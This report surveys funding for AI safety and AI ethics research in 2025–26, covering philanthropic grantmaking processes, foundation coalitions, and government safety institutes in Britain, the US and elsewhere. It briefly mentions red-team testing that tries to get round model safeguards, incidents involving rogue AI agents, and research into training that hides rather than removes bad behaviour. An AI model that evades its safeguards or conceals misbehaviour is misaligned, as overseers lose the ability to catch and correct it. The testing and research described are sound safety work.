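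The Survival and Flourishing Fund used both methods in 2025. In addition to its twelve human recommenders, it used a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that averaged their curves. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on one panel, the Freedom Track, and none came from the synthetic recommender. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic recommender.

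The donor has a lot of power in this process because he decides how far to trust each recommender. Before the round, the fund expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, and the three recommenders on a Fairness Track to direct the same amount. The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. The whole round had an estimated budget of $10 million to $20 million but came to $34.33 million.

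About $9.7 million of that money took the form of matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. Applicants who accepted this condition got a boost from the software, which counted the outside money as part of the benefit. The fund hoped the matching pledges would leave its grantees less dependent on one donor. The quick speculation grants sometimes exceeded what the panel later thought an applicant deserved. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had already been awarded $433,911 when the panel settled on $289,000.

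The curves continue past the point where the money runs out, so the fund could also estimate how a donor with more money would have distributed it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated adding $5 million or $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would have received $780,000 more in the first case and $950,000 more in the second. METR would have received $220,000 more and $1.21 million more. So SecureBio had urgent uses for a limited sum, while METR could use much more money well once the most urgent needs elsewhere had been met. The comparison is rough because the fund had to guess how Tallinn would divide the last $10 million among the recommenders.

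An evaluator can try to game the system. If Ana expected Ben to pay for the laboratory, she could score it low and spend her own share on the course. Mowshowitz concedes such tricks exist but says the other participants would notice them. This protection depends on a small group who know each other and expect to work together again, so it would weaken if the method spread to strangers.

Lack of time is a more pressing problem. In 2026 the panel had more than 200 applications to consider, even after the fund had removed those without an initial endorsement. Each recommender was supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, which allows at most nine minutes per application and leaves no time for meetings. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders, spends more than his 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He had already warned in *The Big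 Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant and had to rely on rules of thumb. In his first round, in 2021, he had struggled to find applications worth funding.

Lightcone Commons keeps the curves and the turns but lets evaluators ignore subjects outside their expertise. It plans four rounds a year, and applicants need to answer only four questions. Any donor who gives at least $100,000 in the year may join and then follow whichever evaluators they like, bring their own, or choose grantees directly. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. Together these fees could reach $1 million in a $20 million round, which is cheap compared with building a foundation. The 2% fee also gives evaluators a reason to please donors, since their pay depends on how much money donors trust them with. An evaluator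 who directs $5 million earns $100,000.

### What a large grant now looks like

In July 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the Resolution grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant equals almost two-fifths of the total value of the AI safety grants Coefficient published for 2025.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on whether the group hires successfully and how much computing it needs. The base is more than three times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round. Splitting the grant this way lets Coefficient promise enough to attract senior researchers without paying for staff who never join. Resolution hasn't said how many years the money should last, so any annual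 figure would be a guess.

Resolution wants to develop mathematical theories of alignment, using AI to do much of the research. Automated researchers can produce more ideas than anyone can test, and Resolution argues that theory would filter them better than experiments alone. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who had led research at Timaeus. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, paying them much more than universities and nonprofits do, but without the equity AI companies offer. The budget covers a lot of computing, but no large training runs.

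Resolution starts with Coefficient as its only funder and intends to seek other donors after it has shown results. Until then, the project could end if Coefficient changed its mind, although its base funding is large enough to give it time to find replacements.

FAR.AI raised a smaller sum from more donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports 2025 commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum runs. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year and open a division to work on ways to check developers' safety claims. It says that having varied funders protects its independence.

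How well FAR.AI is protected against losing a funder depends on how much each one gave, which it doesn't disclose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation was $919,000, about 3% of $30 million, and $719,000 of that was a matching pledge. If one of the other four funders gave most of the rest, FAR.AI would depend on it nearly as much as Resolution depends on Coefficient. If all five gave equal amounts, FAR.AI could lose any one of them and keep operating.

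Coefficient Giving now wants to create organisations as well as support them. Its *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient points out that aviation has bodies that certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing comparable until recently. It thinks the main shortage is of talented people to build such institutions.

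Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of funding:

- Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million give founders 9 to 18 months to test an idea and build a team.
- Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for an organisation's first 18 to 36 months.
- Scale funding runs from $20 million to $200 million or more, for exceptional new teams or established groups that want to grow.

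The largest seed grant would be a hundred times the Long-Term Future Fund's usual maximum. Founders can apply for another grant before their current one ends. For example, two engineers with a promising way to audit models could take $500,000 to test it and apply for several million three months later. Coefficient prefers nonprofits but will also consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated social purpose.

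Anyone may apply to Tailwind, but Coefficient's staff also look for applicants. Coefficient has recruited talent scouts, offered a bounty for successful referrals and increased its own outreach. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it automatically discards those that its systems flag as AI-generated. Such systems make mistakes, so some founders who wrote their own applications may be rejected without a reply or explanation.

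Coefficient holds a short pitch meeting with the strongest candidates and aims to decide quickly afterward. Startup investors work the same way, but they soon see whether customers are paying. Coefficient admits that a nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that it is succeeding, and that a catastrophe that didn't happen is nearly impossible to measure. Its staff will therefore have to judge founders largely on their record and reasoning, even when the founders come back for more money.

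### More money from the same donors

Manifund expected donations to be much higher in 2026 than in 2025. It estimated that Coefficient was more than doubling its AI safety giving and Macroscopic was more than tripling its. Longview appeared to have already tripled its giving.

The evidence for Longview's 2026 funding is weak. The total for AI risk on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and Manifund doubled the $177 million difference to estimate the full year. But a Longview employee had said that it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. If those figures refer to AI, the two years could account for nearly all of the $89 million and leave almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. The $89 million total may have been out of date, in which case part of the apparent growth consists of older grants.

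Not every donor is growing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds, about the same as it had estimated for 2025. It had set aside $6 million to $12 million of that for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, according to a copy of its plans on Granted AI, which leaves less for AI. The fund spent far more than it had estimated in 2025, however, and could do so again.

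Manifund was also struck that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large donors had all worked on AI safety for a long time. It found that the public's growing interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, Longview started in 2018, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic both date from 2019. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023, but it is small by comparison. Lightcone Commons is new, though much of its first money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

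The field's growth therefore still depends on a few people, and a research group that Coefficient and Tallinn have turned down has few other places to ask for $10 million. Mowshowitz expects this to change when OpenAI and Anthropic employees can sell their shares, but he expects most of these new donors to be very busy and to know little about choosing grants. Unless they bring their own evaluators, they may rely on the people who advise the existing donors.

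## Who pays for research on bias, rights and social harm?

Much of the private money for AI ethics research comes from large American foundations that worked on other causes long before they turned to AI. They tend to treat AI as a new part of the problems they already work on. For example, a foundation that has paid lawyers to fight housing discrimination may start paying researchers to study the software landlords use to screen tenants.

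### The joint pledge of 2023

Ten of these foundations announced a joint AI initiative on November 1, 2023, alongside policies that Vice President Kamala Harris presented in London. Their goals were to protect democracy and rights, use AI to serve the public, make AI benefit workers, hold AI companies accountable and support international rules. Their grants paid for work such as defending elections against disinformation and holding companies responsible for racial bias, according to Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023).

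It is hard to say how much money the ten foundations promised, because sources describe the $200 million differently. Omidyar Network wrote that they were "collectively contributing" more than $200 million. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said they already "have $200 million invested in this field". Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that they would invest at least $200 million and that some had begun making grants. A three-year grant from 2022 would count under Open Society's wording but not under a strict reading of Devex's. The foundations announced no deadline and no breakdown by member, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was new or whether all of it arrived.

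In 2025, six of the ten founded a second coalition, Humanity AI, with four foundations that had not joined the first.

| Foundation | Origin of its money | 2023 initiative | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Cars | Yes | Yes |
| MacArthur | Insurance and property | Yes | Yes |
| Omidyar Network | eBay | Yes | Yes |
| Packard | Hewlett-Packard | Yes | Yes |
| Kapor | Lotus software | Yes | Yes |
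| Mozilla | The Firefox browser | Yes | Yes |
| Open Society | George Soros's hedge fund | Yes | No |
| Democracy Fund | eBay | Yes | No |
| Heising-Simons | Finance | Yes | No |
| Wallace Global Fund | Seed corn | Yes | No |
| Doris Duke | Tobacco and electricity | No | Yes |
| Lumina | Student loans | No | Yes |
| Mellon | Banking | No | Yes |
| Siegel Family Endowment | A hedge fund | No | Yes |

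Five of these fourteen got their money from technology companies. Mozilla still depends for most of its income on Google, a leading AI developer, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, co-chaired by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, launched on October 14, 2025, with a promise from its members of $500 million over five years (Omidyar Network, 2025). That averages $10 million a year per member. The five-year total is about a fifth more than the $409 million in AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving published for 2025 alone.

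Members give out part of the $500 million on their own, through what they call aligned grants, and the rest jointly from a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that handles money for other donors. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes both routes but doesn't give the amount for each. An aligned grant may be one that the foundation would have made anyway. If Lumina, which works on higher education, had already planned to spend $3 million on AI in universities, it could count that towards the total without spending more. MacArthur describes the whole sum as new investment, but checking this would require a record of each member's earlier plans.

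MacArthur's own first set of aligned grants came to $10 million. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics got $2 million each. Three others got $1 million each, including the Pulitzer Center, for a network of journalists who investigate AI, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, for research on measuring AI's effects on jobs. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group got $500,000 each.

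The pooled fund announced its first grants on May 12, 2026. The total in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) includes $10 million set aside for an open call that had not yet begun. Of the other $8 million, $3 million went to AI Civics, a project in which Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. At least nine organisations got $500,000 each. They include critics of the technology industry, such as AI Now and TechEquity, and the Partnership on AI, a forum that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2016.

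MacArthur's $10 million and the pooled fund's $8 million together make up less than 4% of the pledge. Other members may have made aligned grants, so the coalition isn't necessarily behind schedule. But a year after the coalition announced the $500 million in October 2025, applicants could compete for much less than that.

Humanity AI opened that competition on September 10, 2026, with applications due by October 21 (Humanity AI, 2026). Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers American nonprofits grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, paid upfront where possible. The fund could therefore make ten grants of the maximum size or about 130 of the minimum. The competition covers education, work and culture, but not democracy or security, the other two of the coalition's five original subjects.

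The call also excludes projects that are mainly research, and it requires the people affected by a technology to set a project's goals and lead it. A computer scientist's study of whether a hiring program marks down applicants with foreign names probably wouldn't qualify on its own. It might qualify if a union designed it with her and planned to use the results to bargain over how employers hire. Humanity AI says it would fund audits and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities, so it could pay for some hazard monitoring.

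### How the ethics institutes are financed

Timnit Gebru, a coauthor of *Gender Shades*, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out. It started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). DAIR was then a project of Code for Science and Society, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for projects that aren't charities themselves.

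Fiscal sponsorship makes grants harder to trace. The Ford Foundation's grants database lists Code for Science and Society as the recipient of two grants for DAIR, $1 million in 2021 and $1.1 million in 2023, so anyone adding up grants by recipient would leave both out of DAIR's total. Later grants went to DAIR directly, including $1.25 million from the Ford Foundation (*General Support*), $1 million from the Ford Foundation for a group of African language-technology startups, and $800,000 from the MacArthur Foundation (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*).

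| Funder | Approved | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | October 2021 | $1 million | To March 2024 | Core support |
| Ford | August 2023 | $1.1 million | October 2023 to September 2025 | Core support |
| Ford | April 2025 | $1.25 million | January 2025 to September 2026 | General support |
| Ford | July 2025 | $1 million | August 2025 to July 2028 | African language startups |
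| MacArthur | 2025 | $800,000 | 22 months | General support |
| Humanity AI | May 2026 | $500,000 | — | Connecting community researchers |

Ford's grants to DAIR add up to $4.35 million. If its 2021 grant was part of the launch money, the launch money and the later grants in the table total $8.35 million, and Ford gave about half. Ford and MacArthur both belong to Humanity AI, so it is not an entirely new funder. Ford's general support was due to end in September 2026, so DAIR depends heavily on whether Ford renews it.

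DAIR has some protection against a delay. Siviq, a database of American nonprofits, lists DAIR's net assets as $5.43 million and its salaries as $646,151, based on a tax filing. On paper, the assets would cover those salaries for more than eight years. However, American accounting rules require a nonprofit to record an unconditional multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it, so the assets may include money that hasn't arrived yet. They may also include money that DAIR can spend only on a particular project.

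Gebru has worried about this dependence herself. In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interviewer asked how DAIR dealt with foundations that technology executives support or lead. She said most of its grants were unrestricted, but she didn't know how long this would last and didn't want to start catering to a particular group of funders. She hoped DAIR could earn some of its money and was considering services such as algorithmic audits. If companies bought those audits, that income would also raise concerns about DAIR's independence.

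DAIR describes itself as free from "Big Tech's pervasive influence", but that description isn't a rule about donations. The AI Now Institute refuses corporate donations. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017 while working at Microsoft and Google respectively. AI Now campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, so taking their money would invite doubts about its motives whatever it published. It has the $2 million from MacArthur for work on national security and AI, and Humanity AI's $500,000 for work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. These grants make it easier to refuse company money, but MacArthur had a part in both, so AI Now could lose support if MacArthur changed its mind.

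Data & Society similarly argues in its *Annual Report* (2026) that companies driven by profit won't steer society towards a just future. The accounts in its *Financial Statements* (2026) end on May 31, 2025, before it received MacArthur's $500,000 or took the lead role in the $3 million AI Civics project. Later accounts will include the new money, but part of it will pay for public meetings rather than research, and another part may go to Data & Society's partner.

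The Algorithmic Justice League, which has also been a project of Code for Science and Society, is closer to hazard monitoring. Its work includes a tool for people to report harm they have suffered from an AI system and find help. Researchers testing models in a laboratory can miss such harms, because they may appear only when a welfare office or an employer uses the system on real people. Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*, founded the League, and the MacArthur Foundation has given it flexible support.

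### Smaller grants and different aims

Public-interest foundations usually give an organisation between a few hundred thousand dollars and $2 million. The McGovern Foundation, which also supports the OECD's incident monitor, gave the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation $500,000 for policy analysis and tests for online discrimination, and gave Amnesty International $750,000, partly for a global campaign on AI. Some catastrophic-risk funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, make far smaller grants, but the largest catastrophic-risk grants are much bigger. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* records that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. That was more than everything Humanity AI's pooled fund had announced by then, including the open call.

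The two kinds of funder judge success differently. A catastrophic-risk funder can justify a very large grant by a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, because the disaster would do so much harm. A foundation concerned with rights more often asks who is being harmed now and whether the grant gives those people any power over the outcome. A tenants' group may not need $20 million to challenge a screening program. But some of this research, such as testing many widely used models in dozens of languages, would be expensive, and grants of $500,000 limit what researchers can propose.

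Coefficient's main donors regard AI as one of the most important problems in the world and spend accordingly, while Ford and Mellon must weigh AI grants against grants for museums, universities and voting rights. These competing commitments would keep their AI grants modest even if they thought AI just as urgent.

Some funders pay for both kinds of work. Packard, a member of both coalitions, gave $150,000 for the scientists' dialogues on reducing AI risks. Omidyar Network's statement on the 2023 pledge mentioned "both current and extreme harms". An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) that the fund's Fairness Track looks for ways to empower people with little power, resist monopolies in AI and include more countries in its governance. These could also be a public-interest foundation's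 goals. But Jaan Tallinn's first priority is preventing human extinction, and the Fairness Track directed only about 5% of the fund's 2025 round.

Coefficient's 2026 call for proposals on health and economic wellbeing in a world transformed by AI offered $10 million to $30 million in total, with grants from under $100,000 to $10 million, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). The call's economic half overlaps with Humanity AI's interest in work, but the call isn't mainly about civil rights or bias.

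Some grantees would object to being grouped with catastrophic-risk research. In DAIR's *Second Year Anniversary*, Gebru contrasts the real harms of AI with "imagined 'existential risks'". Other grantees fit more easily into both ethics and catastrophic-risk research. AI Now's work on national security, for example, concerns systems whose failure could violate someone's rights or kill many people at once.

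### Research councils

Public research agencies can support university researchers whose work doesn't fit a foundation's campaign. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced £31 million in 2023 for Responsible AI UK, a network of universities led from Southampton. That is more than twice what Humanity AI's pooled fund had announced by May 2026. One of the network's projects, a £3.5 million effort led from Glasgow, is developing ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems. The Arts and Humanities Research Council separately committed £15.9 million over six years to BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), which brings historians, artists, philosophers and lawyers into work on AI. The University of Edinburgh leads BRAID with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society.

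In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) once shared the cost of this kind of research with companies and foundations. From 2019 it ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, which paid half. In January 2024 it offered $16 million for research on the responsible design of technology, with partners including the Ford Foundation, the Siegel Family Endowment and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

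In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would stop supporting misinformation research that could be used to restrict protected speech, and that projects to widen participation in science must not favour some groups over others. In the following weeks it cancelled more than a thousand grants, only some of which concerned AI. A federal judge later ordered the government to restore grants to University of California researchers. A study of whether a lending model disadvantages black applicants doesn't necessarily break the new rules, but a researcher planning one now has to guess how officials will read the proposal, and may choose a safer subject.

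## What do governments pay for?

Governments pay for AI safety mainly through their AI safety institutes. Research councils also fund safety work, along with responsible AI, but their safety spending is harder to pick out of their budgets. The British institute is the clearest example because it is large and the government publishes a yearly figure for its funding. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models.

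### What Britain's institute does with its money

In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no power to stop a company releasing a model.

AISI's staff often get access to a model before the public does. They set it dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and try to get round the safeguards that should make it refuse. They tell the developer about any weaknesses they find, ideally in time to fix them before release. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, AISI had tested more than 30 models, employed over 100 technical staff and secured access agreements with the major developers. AISI also gives away Inspect, its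 software for running such tests, so other evaluators don't have to write their own.

AISI has priority access to Britain's public research computers, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025. The government buys those machines from a separate budget, so AISI's work costs the public more than its budget shows.

DSIT (2026) planned to spend £60 million on research and development at AISI in 2026–27, £9 million (13%) less than the previous year's final budget. DSIT published the figure as background for a parliamentary committee and warned that it wasn't a firm commitment.

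The government had settled the cut a year earlier. In June 2025 it gave AISI £240 million in its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, which Highways Magazine reports was to cover 2026–27 to 2029–30. AISI's share comes to £60 million a year if spread evenly over those four years. Press reports sometimes give the £240 million without the period, which makes AISI's annual budget look four times as large as it is.

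In October 2026 the government changed course and promised AISI another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

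HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give a period for the £120 million. If AISI received it in equal parts over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year, well above the level before the cut. Over six years, it would rise to only £80 million a year.

The £120 million was part of a security package worth more than £415 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a technology trade association. The rest includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for automated cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Most of this money is for protecting the country from attacks, whether or not an AI model causes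 them, and a narrow count of AI safety funding would exclude it.

The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits are as hard to value as Nvidia's donated computing.

### Testing in-house or paying others

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tests models, advises governments and does research, and it also mentions more than £15 million in grants. That isn't a yearly figure, but even if AISI had paid it all out in one year, it would have used only about a quarter of a £60 million budget, so most of the budget probably goes on the institute's own staff and running costs.

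Governments have practical reasons to keep testing in-house. A company that lends out an unreleased model wants few people to have access to it, and a government may not want to publish a method for getting a model to help with a weapon. Grants are better suited to slow research that anyone can read, and they let AISI support mathematicians who would not leave a university for the civil service.

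AISI's Challenge Fund, a small example, offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Some related public money goes through other bodies. Sims reported in Security Matters that the British government gave an initial £8.22 million to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which counts AISI among its several partners.

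### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to a letter from US House members (2026) asking for more. The wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ makes the $55 million a minimum and the $10 million a maximum. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

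Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding gap looks larger than that, because at $1.34 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's $10 million.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gets $8 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so $10 million is not unusually small for a policy office in Washington. But CAISI, unlike a policy office, has to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House office, made this point to Congress in July 2026 when he agreed that CAISI could use more money.

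Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that more money buys more testing, because the White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Transformer's sources say CAISI kept testing models throughout, so it may have found weaknesses it didn't publish. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's summary from November, describes a centre with a new name, no permanent head and still no publications, which a larger budget alone wouldn't change.

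Several larger figures for CAISI were in circulation by late 2026, and none of them was money it could spend.

| Sum | What it is | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for one year | Appropriated by Congress for fiscal 2026 | January 2026 |
| $28 million for one year | Requested by the administration for fiscal 2027 | June 2026 |
| $20 million a year | In a House bill to give CAISI a basis in law | July 2026 |
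| $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | In the bill as reported later | November 2026 |

The $28 million figure comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation that lists CAISI's existing budget as $11 million. The administration wanted to expand CAISI while shrinking NIST as a whole. Excluding projects that members of Congress had chosen themselves, NIST's total budget would have fallen from $1,184 million to $854 million.

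The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, proposed raising its figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. By November the text included $100 million a year, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), and its supporters hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on January 3, 2027. Passing it wouldn't guarantee CAISI the money, because a law of this kind normally authorises spending up to a limit and Congress has to appropriate the actual sum separately. If Congress appropriated the full amount, CAISI's funding would exceed AISI's £60 million.

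The appropriation was also unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, included $1.1 billion for NIST, but its summary gave no figure for CAISI. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Such laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's funding level.

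The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, notes that the administration could fund this without waiting for Congress, by moving existing NIST money or drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. It compares the cost of an adequate CAISI to that of one F-35A fighter. One-off money could buy computing, but engineers considering leaving permanent jobs would want to know how their salaries would be funded in later years.

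### Other governments

Other governments have mostly published a single total covering several years, often when they set up their institutes. The table shows the latest yearly figure for Britain and the United States, and an official sum with its date for each of the others.

| Body | Official sum | Yearly or multi-year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million | Yearly, 2026–27 | Planned spending, May 2026 |
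| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Yearly, fiscal 2026 | Appropriated, January 2026 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Initial funding, not a yearly budget | Allocated, 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | Federal budget, 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | — | — | Part of a larger public agency |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | — | — | Part of a state research institute |
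| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million | Several years | Given to its host centre, 2022 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | ₹204.6 million | Five years | For all "safe and trusted AI" work, 2024 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | — | National AI plan, December 2025 |

These bodies do different jobs. The EU AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, so its budget also covers lawyers and officials who do no testing. It buys some technical knowledge from outside, including advice from METR on loss of control. Singapore's sum went to a centre at Nanyang Technological University that was working on digital trust two years before it became the country's safety institute.

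Canada's C$50 million averages C$10 million a year. India's ₹204.6 million, about $2.5 million at 2024 exchange rates, averages roughly half a million dollars a year. It comes from a national AI programme of ₹103.7 billion that spends most heavily on computing. That amount can support a few university projects, but not a staff like AISI's. Because a weakness that a developer fixes for British users is normally fixed for everyone, India and Canada could still benefit from AISI's tests, and each government has a reason to let another one pay for testing.

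### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for alignment research with public money and gifts from companies and philanthropists. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

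Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the other backers. The companies include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and the philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Public money comes from UK Research and Innovation, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the British research agency ARIA, among others. Because some of the £27 million comes from these public bodies' budgets, adding it to those budgets would count that money twice.

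The money was meant to fund about 60 projects, at an average of £450,000 each. Grants usually range from £50,000, which might pay a junior researcher for a year, to £1 million, which could support a team. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

AISI's stated rule is that donors have no influence over which projects it selects. Suppose a team applies for £400,000 to show that a training method OpenAI relies on hides bad behaviour instead of removing it. Under the rule, OpenAI can't veto the application or direct its £5.6 million to a less critical team. A researcher who wouldn't take a grant directly from OpenAI might accept one on these terms.

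OpenAI's money affects which projects get funded, even though OpenAI doesn't choose them. If AISI ranks the applications and funds them from the top down, the extra £5.6 million pays for about twelve more projects of average cost. Those projects would be the first to lose funding if OpenAI stopped giving.

The rule also can't stop a donor from choosing which fund to support. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the project "complements our internal alignment work". A company has less reason to give to a fund whose subject isn't useful to it, such as one that helps unions bargain over AI at work.

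Computer Weekly reports that an expert advisory board leads the project, and one of its members, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nothing suggests that he has favoured the company, and few people know the subject as well as he does. But a rule about donors may not cover an adviser who sits on a donor's board, so AISI would need a separate rule requiring him to step aside when OpenAI has an interest in the result.

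### Research programmes outside the institutes

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious projects that might fail. In 2024 it set out a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to supplement testing with mathematical proof. Tests show only how a system behaved in situations the testers thought of, and an advanced system will face others.

To apply this idea to a power grid, for example, researchers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise safety requirement, such as keeping the chance of a blackout in any week below one in a million. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that its plan meets the requirement. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the operators use the plan only if the proof passes, so nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it reached its answer.

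The weak point is the model of the grid. If the researchers left out how old transformers fail in a heatwave, the checker could approve a plan that causes a blackout. Writing a good enough model is hard for a power grid and much harder for a system that talks to millions of people, so the method may work only for some uses of AI.

ARIA's £59 million for AI safety, spread over four years, is about £15 million a year. The agency's whole budget for 2026–27 is £220 million, £36.3 million more than the year before, according to DSIT. Pinsent Masons reported that the Spending Review promised ARIA at least £1 billion in total. ARIA therefore has room to expand its safety work, but it has to weigh that against projects in different sciences.

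In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the best-known programme of this kind, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which had $20 million for 2023 and 2024. It funded university research on systems that learn from data, such as the software in a self-driving car. Applicants had to explain how they would show that the whole system was safe, including in conditions absent from its training data. For example, a vision program that recognises pedestrians 99.9% of the time in tests may still be dangerous if it fails whenever it snows.

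The programme was planned for only two years, shorter than most doctorates. AI Forge's grants cover some similar subjects but last only a year. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 again proposed cutting the budgets of both NSF and NIST, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress resisted such cuts the year before, and the Senate's draft would give NSF $8.8 billion.

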